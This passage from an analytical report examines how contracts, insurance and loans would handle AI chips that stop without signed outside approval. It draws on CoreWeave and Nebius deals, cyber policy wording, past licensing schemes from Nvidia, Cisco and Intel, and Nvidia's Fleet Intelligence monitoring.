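Nebius's contract also lets Microsoft take credits or cancel individual instalments of capacity if Nebius delivers late or misses its uptime requirements, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). Cancelling by instalment would limit the damage from a fault at one site, but a global stop would put all running instalments at risk at once.

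In November 2025 CoreWeave cut the top of its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.35 billion to $5.15 billion because an outside developer was late in finishing data centres. The affected customer agreed to a new delivery schedule and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value (Fortune, 2025). This suggests that customers might accept an extension after a short stop. It is weaker evidence that they would accept one after a long pause, since this customer knew the buildings were coming.

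A long pause would also give customers the right to cancel. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, if a force majeure event lasts 30 days in a row, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave has not yet earned. An 18-month pause would pass that limit after the first month. Customers might not cancel, because compute would be scarce and they would want to keep their place. But a customer short of cash would have a strong reason to ask for its money back.

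Those refunds could be very large. CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue at the end of March, mostly payment for services it had yet to provide. In November it expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months. Operators tend to spend such money on chips and buildings, so they would owe refunds when they had no income and their main assets were idle. Customers that paid in advance would rely on the operator surviving the pause to get their refunds.

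An operator might break an existing contract by installing disableable chips. CoreWeave promises OpenAI that the service will be free of "restrictions on Customer's receipt and permitted use". A chip that needs weekly permission arguably breaks that promise even while the chip is running, although CoreWeave could reply that the clause is about legal claims on the equipment. CoreWeave may substitute similar hardware without asking OpenAI only if availability does not suffer. OpenAI would therefore have good grounds to object if CoreWeave replaced existing chips with disableable ones or made them disableable through firmware.

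### Is a late signature force majeure?

The hardest case is an operator that knew, when it bought the chips, that they would stop without approval. The two CoreWeave contracts differ on foreseeability. In the OpenAI contract, the clause lists natural disasters, war, pandemics, power and telecoms outages, and government actions or restrictions, then adds "any other similar unforeseeable event". It also requires that the operator could not reasonably have worked around the event and did not cause it through negligence. The Meta contract has no foreseeability test and covers circumstances beyond CoreWeave's reasonable control, including acts of government and disruptions involving hardware or software that CoreWeave neither possesses nor controls.

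The operator's best argument is that it has no power over the signers. Once an approval is late, nobody in the data centre can restart the chips, by design. The operator can also argue that it knew a stop was possible but not when it would happen. The same is true of wars and power cuts, which companies still list in these clauses. On one reading, the word "unforeseeable" applies only to events that are not on the list, so a pause ordered by governments would qualify if it were listed, however predictable it was.

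The customer can answer that the operator did have control, because it chose the chip. It could have avoided the problem by buying uncontrolled chips or keeping some in reserve. The weekly approval requirement is in the chip's specification, so a missed approval is easier to foresee than a flood. The signers also might not count as a government, particularly if they are international bodies whose decisions have no legal force in the operator's country.

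Whether the operator is excused when the chips stop depends largely on why it bought them. If the law required them, the operator had no real choice, and the customer's argument against excusing it is much weaker. If the operator accepted them in return for a discount, it took the risk for its own benefit and has a poor claim to be excused. The customer's argument is also weaker if the customer knew about the approvals when it signed.

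New York law governs both contracts, but no court has ruled on a withheld chip signature. The table gives the more natural reading of each clause for an operator that bought the chips voluntarily.

| What stopped the chips | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Outside telecoms failure | Probably force majeure | Probably force majeure |
| Fault in a signer's equipment | Doubtful, because the risk was foreseeable | Probably, because the equipment is outside CoreWeave's control |
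| Pause ordered by governments | Probably | Probably |
| Refusal because the operator broke a rule | No | Probably not |
| Attack on the approval system | Arguable | Probably |

Under the OpenAI contract, an operator that won this argument would avoid credits and damages but would not be paid while its chips were idle. It is much safer to name the approval system in the contract and say who pays if the chips stop.

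### Choosing who bears the loss

The simplest clause for an operator excludes downtime caused by any approval failure from the uptime promise. AI companies would resist it because they would bear nearly all of the loss. Operators are currently in a good position to insist on it. In November 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive said the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). If customers accepted the exclusion but demanded a lower rent, the operator would pay for the risk every month instead of when the chips stopped.

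An exclusion from uptime credits will probably fail to cover a stop if it mentions only "government action" and the signers are not governments. It is also open to challenge if it excuses the operator's own mistakes, such as failing to pass a valid signature to the chips, because a customer would call that negligence. The clause should also specify whether fees continue during the stop, since an exclusion from credits doesn't settle that.

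Sharing the loss could mean that the customer stops paying, the operator owes no credits, and the contract runs longer to make up the lost time. This resembles the deal CoreWeave made over its late data centres. Operators with fixed loan payments would dislike it because the rent would arrive too late to cover them. After a long pause, customers would dislike it too, because they would be committed to renting older chips. A clause with no limit on the extension is therefore likely to fail, as is one that lets the customer cancel after 30 days. Alternatively, the customer could pay half the rent while the chips were idle. That would split the example fleet's $3.4 billion loss from a pause equally, but AI companies would have to pay $1.7 billion while earning little from their models.

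A cap limits the customer's total compensation, for example to one month's fees. Large customers would want a higher cap, and operators would want one cap to cover every claim arising from the same stop. Caps work well when failures happen separately, because the operator can pay one customer out of the rent from the others. In a global stop, all the claims arrive together. With a cap of one month's fees, the example fleet's owner could owe up to $197 million in a month when it earned nothing. It is a warning sign if the total possible payments exceed the cash the operator could raise without any rent.

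Operators might prefer to pass the loss to the chip maker, which chose the design. The chip maker would resist most strongly, because one late signature would bring claims from every buyer. With ten million of these chips in service, each renting for $2.74 an hour, it would owe about $329 million in lost rent alone for a 12-hour lapse. For an 18-month pause it would owe hundreds of billions of dollars, which no company could credibly promise to pay.

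A chip maker could more realistically make a narrower promise, accepting liability for faults in its own checking circuits and for any server it runs to pass approvals to customers. As a partial precedent, NVIDIA (2025) covers its cloud products with a service-level agreement that includes an attestation service, which remotely checks that a chip is genuine and in a trusted state. But it is much easier to promise that a server will stay online than that three international bodies will sign. If the promise covers only the server, the operator still has no protection from an ordered pause. The operator would probably get nothing from the signers either, because many international organisations are immune from ordinary lawsuits.

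Any clause that treats lapses and ordered pauses differently also needs an agreed way to tell them apart, since they look the same from inside the data centre. If the chip maker pays for lapses and customers bear the cost of ordered pauses, each side would have reason to classify a silent failure as the kind the other pays for. To avoid a long dispute, the contract could rely on a public statement from the signers, with a deadline and a default answer if none appears.

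## Insuring the stop and borrowing against the chips

An operator that can't pass the loss from a stop to its customers or its chip maker could try to insure it. Any loss it can't insure threatens its lenders, because neoclouds buy chips largely with borrowed money and repay it from the rent. Insurers and lenders wrote the policies and loans described here for ordinary chips. How they would treat chips that can be disabled is an inference from the wording and prices of those policies and loans, not a position any of them has stated.

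### How insurance for lost income works

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses when it can't operate. The traditional kind is part of a property policy and usually pays only after physical damage, such as a fire. A late approval signature causes no physical damage, so an operator would have to rely on cyber insurance, which covers hacking and often computer failures that no attacker caused.

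Beazley's *Renewal Schedule* (2026) is a simple example. The insurer sold this cyber policy to a small British sports association for £124 plus tax. A cloud company would buy far more cover and negotiate the wording, but the main definitions are not unique to small clients. An American form from Beazley (2021) has nearly the same ones.

The trigger, the event that makes the insurer pay, is either a security breach or a system failure, which the policy defines as "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of Computer Systems". The insurer pays nothing for an interruption shorter than the eight-hour waiting period. For a longer one, the wording appears to cover the whole loss from the beginning, apart from the first £1,000. Corvus Insurance's wording covers only income lost after the waiting period ends. For the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators, a 12-hour lapse would bring in about $3.3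 million if the first policy does cover the whole loss, but only $1.1 million under Corvus's wording if its waiting period were also eight hours.

The sports association's policy has a limit of £500,000, which is the most the insurer will pay. The example fleet earns that in less than three hours. The policy also covers only the first 180 days of lost income, so it would not cover the last year of an 18-month pause, however high the limit.

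Cover for a supplier's failure has a lower limit of £100,000 and applies only to suppliers that provide necessary products or services under a written contract. An AI company that rents chips could use it when its cloud operator's chips stop. But for small clients, Beazley halves the limit if an outage at Amazon, Microsoft, Google or IBM lasts more than 72 hours. An ordered pause would trigger that cut, but a 12-hour lapse would not.

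The policy covers lost profit and continuing costs such as wages. It doesn't cover losses from liability to third parties, and an insurer would probably put service credits in that category. If so, after a 12-hour lapse the insurance would replace at most the $3.3 million of rent, and the owner would pay the much larger credits.

### Testing each kind of stop against the wording

A lapse fits the trigger best, because nobody intended it. But the same policy excludes failures of digital and internet infrastructure outside the client's control, including certificate authorities and "trust service providers". A certificate authority issues digital signatures that let a web browser check that a site is genuine. A signer would grant permission rather than vouch for anyone's identity, but it would also issue signatures that machines check automatically, so an insurer could reasonably argue that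 the exclusion applies.

If the signature was late because a cable broke outside the site, the exclusion clearly applies. The insurer would not replace any rent the operator lost, even if force majeure excused the operator from compensating its customers.

A buyer would find it harder to show that an ordered pause meets the policy's trigger, because the insurer would point out that the signers intended it. The buyer could reply that the definition doesn't specify whose intention matters, and that the buyer itself didn't plan the pause. Courts often read ambiguous insurance wording in the policyholder's favour.

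Another clause weakens that reply. The policy includes extra cover for a shutdown that a government expressly requires, but only if it results from hacking or malicious software. The extra cover would be mostly unnecessary if the ordinary cover already applied to every shutdown a government ordered. The exclusion for government action is less of an obstacle because it concerns the seizure, confiscation or destruction of property or data, and the owner would keep its chips during a pause. An insurer that noticed this gap could easily close it.

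The policy covers attacks that breach the client's own computers or those of its contracted suppliers. If an attacker stopped the chips by breaking into a signer, the operator would be covered only if it had a written contract with that signer. A domestic regulator issuing Petrie's licences might sign such a contract with each operator, but three international bodies publishing one signature for the whole world probably wouldn't.

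If the attacker destroyed the signing keys, the owner might claim under the cover for replacing hardware that a breach has made useless. That clause applies only if software or firmware in the client's equipment has been corrupted or destroyed. Chips that stopped for lack of a key would still have intact firmware, so the insurer would probably refuse the claim.

A state attack might also fall under the exclusion for cyber war, which applies if the attack has a "major detrimental impact" on another state's essential services or security. Beazley's *Catastrophic Cyber Risks*, a guide for brokers, sets that threshold high. Neither the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States nor the WannaCry malware, which affected British hospitals, reached it. A worldwide stop might reach it if enough hospitals and banks depended on the chips. The exclusion does not apply to computers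 outside the affected countries, but a worldwide stop would leave few such computers.

| What stopped the chips | Would this wording cover the operator? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in a signer's equipment | Arguable | Unintended, but the signer may count as excluded infrastructure |
| Outside telecoms failure | No | Infrastructure exclusion |
| Ordered pause | Probably not | The signers intended it |
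| Targeted refusal | Probably not | Intended, and a separate exclusion applies if the operator knowingly broke the law |
| Criminal attack on a signer | Doubtful | The signer probably has no contract with the operator |
| State attack on a signer | Very doubtful | The same problem, and possibly the cyber-war exclusion |

For reliable cover, a buyer would need an extra clause that named a missing approval as a trigger and exempted that trigger from the infrastructure exclusion. Insurers have recently made the exclusion more explicit instead. Beazley's 2021 form excluded internet infrastructure in general terms, and its 2023 wording added the list that names certificate authorities. According to the brokers' guide, outages of such infrastructure have "too widespread an impact to appropriately underwrite or price".

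### Why a shared loss costs more to insure

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. More than 20 claims would come in less than one year in 500, so the insurer is fairly safe with $200 million available. If investors supply the part of the $200 million that premiums don't, and want a 10% yearly return on it, the insurer needs to collect about $109 million in premiums, or $109,000 from each client.

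If one event instead causes all the losses, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It needs to have that $10 billion available every year. On the same terms, it has to collect about $1 billion a year, or $1 million from each client, which is ten times the expected loss.

By this method, if the yearly chance of an 18-month pause is 1%, full insurance would cost the example fleet's owner about $340 million a year, or 14% of income, which few buyers would pay.

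The method overstates the price for an insurer that can use the same money to back unrelated risks, such as storms and shipping losses, as large insurers routinely do. Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, recommends in *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* that insurers spread cyber risk across industries, service providers and company sizes. Spreading cyber risk this way would not protect an insurer against a global pause, which would affect all these groups on the same day. The pause might also cut the value of the insurer's own investments in technology companies just as the claims arrived.

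Insurers sometimes cover risks that many clients share. *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency*, a Bloomberg Law article on the AWS outage of October 2025, cites industry professionals who said that cyber policies generally contained few restrictions on widespread events, because insurers were competing hard for clients. Waiting periods already protect insurers from most short outages. This makes cover for lapses more plausible, but it is little evidence that insurers would cover a stop lasting a year or more.

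### CrowdStrike and AWS

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies, apart from Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Cyber insurance would probably cover no more than 10% to 20% of that, because many companies had large deductibles and low policy limits. The average loss was $44 million per company, with airlines losing about $143 million each and manufacturers about $6 million.

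Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk analysts CyberCube also expected insurers to cover only a small part of the damage. Parametrix estimated that healthcare companies had the largest total loss, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 was smaller. Parametrix estimated that it cost American companies $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). The most severe phase lasted about two hours and 36 minutes, and a patchier one lasted another seven and a half hours. Neither phase alone would have outlasted an eight-hour waiting period.

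CyberCube estimated that the same outage caused insured losses of $38 million to $581 million worldwide, and thought the low end more likely. If the true figure was about $40 million, insurers paid for at most 8% of the American losses Parametrix estimated, though the comparison is rough because the two firms measured different things. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reports that CyberCube described the outage as the kind of event insurers model and price for.

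| Event | Estimated total loss | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion (500 large US companies, without Microsoft) | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion |
| AWS, October 2025 | $0.5 billion to $0.65 billion (US companies) | $0.04 billion to $0.58 billion (worldwide) |
| 12-hour lapse, ten million chips | $0.33 billion in rent | Unknown |
| 18-month pause, ten million chips | $342 billion in rent | Unknown |

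The last two rows use the $2.74 hourly rent and leave out losses by the operators' customers. If those customers lost another $4 for every $1 of rent, the 12-hour lapse would cost about $1.6 billion in all, less than a third of the CrowdStrike estimate. Insurers have already absorbed events of that size. The pause would cost more than 60 times the CrowdStrike estimate in rent alone, and more than 300 times the most that Parametrix expected cyber insurers to pay for that outage.

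### Other ways to cover a stop

Political risk insurance protects investors when a government takes their property or cancels a licence they depend on. Of the four kinds of stop, it suits a targeted refusal best, particularly when a foreign government withholds approval for political reasons. It suits an ordered pause badly because policies usually exclude regulation that applies to everyone equally. Policies also tend to pay only after a loss has lasted many months, so a six-month refusal might end too soon to qualify. Cover would be even harder to arrange if the signer was an international body, because policies normally name the government whose actions they insure against.

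A parametric policy pays a fixed sum when a defined event happens, without requiring the policyholder to prove its loss. This suits Buterin's scheme because anyone could check on the blockchain whether all three signatures appeared on time. The insurer and the buyer would not have to argue about whether the signers meant to stop the chips.

For example, the policy could pay the example fleet's owner $274,000 for every hour without approval, from the ninth hour to the 72nd. It would pay $1.1 million for a 12-hour lapse and $17.5 million for a long pause. With 0.156 lapses a year and a 1% chance of a long pause, the expected payment is about $350,000 a year. Even if the insurer kept the full $17.5 million available and paid investors 10% for it, the premium would be about $1.9 million, or 0.08% of income.

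The 72-hour cap makes this insurance affordable. If ten million chips were insured on the same terms, a pause would cost insurers about $1.75 billion, roughly 60% more than the top of Parametrix's range for insured CrowdStrike losses. But the payout would cover only about half of one percent of the fleet owner's loss from a long pause. The definition of the event also needs care. After the AWS outage, Parametrix told Artemis, a publication about insurance-linked investments, that the outage might trigger some cyber policies but was too small to count as a catastrophic event. Similarly, a policy whose coverage began at 24 hours would pay the buyer nothing for a 12-hour lapse.

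Governments have stepped in before when insurers withdrew from a shared risk. After IRA bombings in London in the early 1990s, British insurers set up Pool Re, a common fund for terrorism claims, which the Treasury supports if the money runs out. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under the act, the federal government now pays 80% of insured terrorism losses above a threshold for each insurer, and the scheme is capped at $100 billion a year.

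A pause on ten million chips would cost about $228 billion a year in rent, so a copy of the American scheme would reach its ceiling in about five months. The bigger difference is that a government doesn't choose when terrorists attack, but it might help decide when chips stop. Having to pay for that decision could make it reluctant to order a needed pause. If it had no influence over the signers, its taxpayers would be insuring other people's decisions. State reinsurance is better suited to lapses and attacks, which leaves pauses to some form of public compensation.

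### How neoclouds borrow against chips

A neocloud usually sets up a separate company to borrow the money, buy the chips and hold the customer's contract. The customer's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the rent stops, the lender can take the chips and rent or sell them to somebody else.

CoreWeave completed a loan of this kind in early December 2026, borrowing $4.35 billion for six years at 3 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion and paid 98.75 cents for each dollar of debt. The collateral is the chips that serve a contract with Meta, and CoreWeave repays the loan in stages over its life.

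The Meta contract greatly affects the price of the loan. In late November bankers were discussing a yield of 7% to 7.5%, while one of CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 18%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. At the time, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years. Lenders who would charge CoreWeave a very high rate will therefore lend at a much lower rate to a company that holds only its chips and a good contract. If the chips could be disabled, both they and the contract might be worth less.

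Other recent loans show how much the customer contract affects the rate.

| Borrower | Size | Rate above benchmark | Repaid by | Customer contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points (or about 5.9% fixed) | March 2032 | Meta, worth at least $19 billion |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.5 points | September 2031 | Several customers, averaging three years |
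| Lambda, August 2026 | $926 million | 3 points | December 2030 | One committed customer |
| CoreWeave, December 2026 | $4.35 billion | 3 points | Late 2032 | Meta |

The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) gives the terms of the March loan, and Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) gives the value of the Meta contracts. Under30CEO's *Non Dilutive Funding* describes the loan to Lambda, another American neocloud.

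In the August loan to CoreWeave, lenders took the risk that customers would leave before the loan was repaid, and charged much more for it. CoreWeave said the deal showed lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, and that investors wanted more of the debt than was on offer. So lenders will accept a new risk at a price, at least when the chips can be rented to someone else. In a global pause they couldn't be, because no other customer could use them either.

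Lenders can also withdraw quickly when governments interfere with chips. The Business Times reported that billions of dollars of loans to Chinese firms were on hold by late November after new American restrictions on access to chips. The comparison is loose because those restrictions affect whether borrowers can get chips at all, but a rule that let outsiders stop chips already in service would worry the same lenders.

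### What a pause would do to the repayments

If CoreWeave's $4.35 billion loan carries 7% annual interest and the borrower repays it in 72 equal monthly payments, each payment would be about $74 million, and the borrower would still owe $3.10 billion after two years. The actual schedule may differ.

If a pause began then and the rent stopped, the borrower would miss $890 million of payments in 12 months or $1.33 billion in 18. Interest would keep adding to the debt. The table assumes that the lenders agree to wait and that the chips earn their old rent as soon as they restart.

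| | 12-month pause | 18-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Debt when the chips restart | $3.32 billion | $3.44 billion |
| Monthly payment needed to finish on time | $103 million | $125 million |
| Delay if the payment stays at $74 million | 16 months | 24 months |

If the chips normally earn $1.40 after running costs for every $1 of loan payments, they bring in about $104 million a month, just enough to repay the loan on time after a 12-month pause. After an 18-month pause, the borrower would need about $21 million more each month to finish on time. If it paid only $104 million a month, it would finish about seven months late, when the chips were about six and a half years old.

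On these figures, lenders who wait could get all their money back with interest. The main risks are that customers cancel during the wait, as OpenAI's contract would allow after 30 days of force majeure, or that better chips push rents down. The borrower also has to pay for buildings and staff while it has no income. Taking the chips would not help the lenders during a pause, so they would have good reason to agree in advance that missed payments in an ordered pause don't count as a default. Waiting would not help if an attacker destroyed the signing keys.

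### What lenders could ask for

The simplest protection for lenders is a higher interest rate. If the yearly chance of a pause is 1%, and lenders expect to lose 60% of the debt in a pause, they need an extra 0.6 percentage points to break even. On $4.35 billion that is $26 million in the first year. At a 5% chance they need 3 points, or about $130 million, which would double the present margin over the benchmark. Lenders would want more than break-even for a loss that hit all their chip loans at once. They would accept a smaller increase if they expected to recover most of the debt by waiting.

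Lenders could also lend less against each chip. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *CoreWeave* that one of the company's loans covers 90% of the cost for one class of customer contract and 75% for another. If $4.35 billion is 90% of what the chips cost, a 75% loan would be $3.63 billion, and the operator would have to find another $725 million.

A reserve is money set aside to make payments when the rent stops. A reserve covering 12 months would hold $890 million, a fifth of the loan, and one covering 18 months would hold almost a third. If the operator borrowed the 12-month reserve at 7% and earned 4% on it, holding it would cost about $27 million a year. The reserve could be much smaller if the lenders agreed to collect only interest during a pause. Two years into the loan, 18 months of interest would be about $325 million. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan already requires cash reserves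 for future payments, according to Trading Center's *Meta e CoreWeave, in preparazione un prestito da 4,5 miliardi secondo Bloomberg*. The size of those reserves would reflect ordinary risks, however.

A guarantee is a promise by someone other than the borrower to repay a loan. CoreWeave's own guarantee would add little, since a global pause would stop its other chips too, and the $8.5 billion loan gives lenders only a limited claim on the company. A promise from Meta to keep paying while the chips were idle would be worth far more. But Cape Fear Advisors points out that customers' duty to pay under CoreWeave's filed contracts depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. Meta would have to give up that protection, and would presumably want a lower rent in return. A government guarantee would protect lenders even better, unless the government also controlled the signatures.

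Lenders who got none of these might offer only short loans, so that they could leave if a pause began to look likely. Nebius borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi in 2026 for 364 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius Says It Is ‘Sequencing’ Its Financing After Getting $3.5B From Citi*. A loan that short would be dangerous for an operator of disableable chips. If an 18-month pause began during the loan, repayment would come due before the pause ended, when the operator had no rent coming in to repay it and no working chips to offer a new lender.

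## What cloud operators and companies have accepted and refused so far

Companies have bought plenty of equipment that checks with its supplier before it works properly, though they have rejected some products of this kind. Since November 2026, cloud operators outside the United States have faced compulsory monitoring software and a new American licence. Because these are real purchases and deadlines, they are better evidence than an estimate of what a sensible buyer would do. But each case differs from a chip that stops without outside approval in ways that limit what we can conclude from it.

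### Products that already need permission

Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing a server. Nvidia has charged for it by licence since 2015. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server, normally for about a day, and renews it automatically. A machine that can't get one runs at full speed for about 20 minutes, then the software caps how fast it can draw images and limits how much of the GPU its programs can use. The cap tightens after a day.

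Large companies buy Nvidia's GPU-sharing software, which works much like a chip that can be disabled, except that without a licence the GPU slows down instead of stopping. However, the customer can run the licence server in its own building with no internet connection, so a broken cable outside the site would have no effect and Nvidia could not cut the customer off overnight. The licence also covers only the sharing software, so an owner who doesn't need to share the GPU can run AI calculations without one. Customers have complained about the price and paperwork, and hobbyists have written programs that imitate Nvidia's licence server, but the scheme has lasted for more than a decade.

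Cisco, the American network equipment maker, imposed stricter terms and later relaxed them. Its Smart Licensing system, which became compulsory on its main business switches and routers around 2018, required each device to register with Cisco and report regularly. Cisco's firewalls normally reported every 30 days and could go 90 days without contact. After that, the owner could not change the settings of features that needed special licences, but the firewall kept filtering traffic. A virtual firewall that had never had a licence ran at only 100 kilobits per second, enough to test a connection and little else.

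Network engineers disliked the extra work, and some ran closed networks that could not contact Cisco at all. Cisco offered them a local server and licences reserved in advance. In 2020, probably partly because of complaints, it dropped advance approval for most licences, where only its revenue was at stake. Most devices now work as soon as the owner switches them on, and the owner reports usage afterwards. Cisco kept advance approval for a small group of licences, mainly for strong encryption that American export law controls.

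Intel On Demand, launched with Intel's 2023 server processors, let customers pay to activate built-in circuits that arrived switched off, for tasks such as compression and encryption. The ordinary processor cores worked without activation. Most activations were permanent, so Intel had no renewal to withhold. Reviewers objected that customers were paying twice for the same silicon. They had made the same objection in 2010, when Intel sold a $50 upgrade card for a cheap desktop processor and soon dropped the card. On Demand seems to have failed too. By late 2025 Intel had archived its public code and appeared to have stopped promoting it.

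| Product | Permission renewed | Without permission | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia vGPU | About daily, from a server the customer can run | Slows in stages | Still on sale |
| Cisco Smart Licensing (original) | Every 30 days, with up to 90 days' leeway | On firewalls, some settings frozen | Loosened in 2020 |
| Intel On Demand | Usually never, after one payment | Extra features stay off | Apparently abandoned |

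Intel's failure is weak evidence of how buyers would react to chips that can stop, since no On Demand customer risked a stop. Cisco's retreat is stronger evidence, because its customers objected to regular reporting even though missing a report did not shut down their networks. A weekly approval that could stop the equipment would bother them more.

On 12 August 2008, a licensing failure affected VMware's software for running virtual machines worldwide. An expiry date left over from a test version took effect in an update, and servers with that update could not start any virtual machine, although machines already running continued. VMware apologised and issued a fix within about a day, and it remained the leading company in its market for years, so buyers can forgive a short worldwide lapse. However, they could get round this one by setting the server's clock back, which designers of disableable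 chips try hard to prevent.

In all these cases the permission came from the company that sold the product. The seller wants the customer's equipment to run, because a customer it cuts off won't buy again and can usually sue under a contract. Vitalik Buterin's three international signers would earn nothing from a cloud operator and would probably have no obligations to it. Their purpose would also be to withhold signatures when many operators wanted to keep running. Buyers' acceptance of supplier licences is fairly good evidence that they will tolerate automatic renewal checks, but weak evidence that they would let an outside body stop their business.

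### Nvidia's case against remote disabling

In August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator questioned it about its H20 chip, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which opposes built-in controls that can remotely disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". Nvidia argues that good security uses several layers so that no one weakness can shut a system down, and that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. It calls such a control a gift to hackers and expects it to destroy trust in American technology. It also says a kill switch is unlike a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional software that the user controls, and compares it instead to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

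Many of these objections concern secret controls, but Buterin's and Petrie's schemes are public, and a buyer would know about the approvals before paying. The table separates the objections that depend on secrecy from those that don't.

| Objection | Does it hold against a disclosed control? |
|---|---|
| The owner doesn't know or consent | Knowledge is no longer an issue; consent still is, if every good chip has the control |
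| Nobody outside can check it for flaws | Mostly not, if the maker publishes the design |
| It is a single point of failure | Yes, for whoever signs the approvals |
| Attackers would target it | Yes |
| Buyers would lose trust | Partly |
| The owner can't remove it | Yes |

Petrie's design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip to protect against an owner who wants to keep it running without permission. The blocks don't address Nvidia's worry that chips will stop when they shouldn't. The signer is still a single point of failure, because one late approval is enough to stop the chips.

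The reply to the point about attackers is somewhat better. An intruder would have to stop a signer from issuing approvals until the existing ones ran out, and a grace period of several days would give the signer time to recover. Owners also already depend on suppliers' secret keys, because Nvidia's GPUs check a signature before they accept new firmware. Such keys do get stolen, though. In 2022 hackers took code-signing certificates from Nvidia, and criminals used them to make malicious software look like Nvidia's. An operator can delay installing a suspicious firmware update, but its chips would stop if a new approval didn't arrive before the grace period ended.

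Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 American government plan for encrypted communications that would have given the government access to copies of the keys. Nvidia cites flaws that researchers found in the system and users' loss of confidence. The example is stronger than Nvidia's emphasis on secrecy suggests, because private buyers stayed away even though the government announced Clipper publicly and made it voluntary. The government itself bought most of the telephone devices that used the chip, and the plan failed within a few years.

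Clipper, however, let officials listen to conversations, while a chip that only checks for a signature need not reveal anything about its owner's work. Petrie's licences would reveal at most who owned the chip requesting one. A bank might refuse Clipper to protect its customers' secrets and still consider a signature-checking chip, for which its main concern would be downtime.

Nvidia also lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of its GPUs. Buterin's and Petrie's schemes are not aimed at the processor inside a scanner, but the example still applies to a hospital that sends its scans to a data centre for analysis. Nvidia's objection that the control would be permanent is the hardest to answer, because the designs depend on permanence. If owners could remove the control, it would not hold in the emergency its supporters have in mind.

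### From optional monitoring to a condition of supply

Nvidia's preferred alternative to hardware controls was software that the customer chooses to install. By December 2025 it had developed a tool that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. According to TRT World, the tool was then an unreleased, optional update that Nvidia had shown privately. The resulting service could not disable GPUs or change how they ran, and customers could inspect its code, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

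Accounts differ on when Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software, mainly because they count different events. Jacobs wrote that Nvidia had already "rolled out" the software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) distinguishes its presentation in 2025 from its general release in May 2026. The software then became compulsory in steps.

| Date | Who had to use it |
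|---|---|
| May 2026 | Nobody; free to any owner or renter of data-centre GPUs |
| 6 November 2026 | New cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report |
| Mid-November 2026 | Partners who wanted to keep their official status, according to one account |
| 30 November 2026 | All neoclouds outside the United States, according to Nvidia |

The two middle steps are less certain than the others. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says that companies now had to use the software to receive Nvidia's cloud-partner badge, but that it was unclear whether existing partners would have to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* says that partners had to join to keep their status, and does not limit this to Southeast Asia. The 30 November announcement made the question about existing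 partners less important, but Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says it disclosed no penalties for failing to comply.

The reason for compulsion was smuggling to China. According to Exame, American prosecutors claim that one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, that about $510 million of equipment reached China in a few weeks, and that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, inspections alone are a poor check, though Nvidia still plans to use them alongside the software.

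Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the firm would adopt the software "if this can help us get approved". He welcomed safeguards that weed out bad customers, but complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He also worried that the new American rules could vilify a whole region.

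His answer suggests that operators will accept monitoring when supply depends on it, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they like it. Nvidia told Martin's publication that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the end of November. That is less than half of the 250,000 that South Korea alone is deploying, so most owners had evidently not installed it while it was optional, even though it was free and provided useful fault reports. Nvidia has not published how many operators refused.

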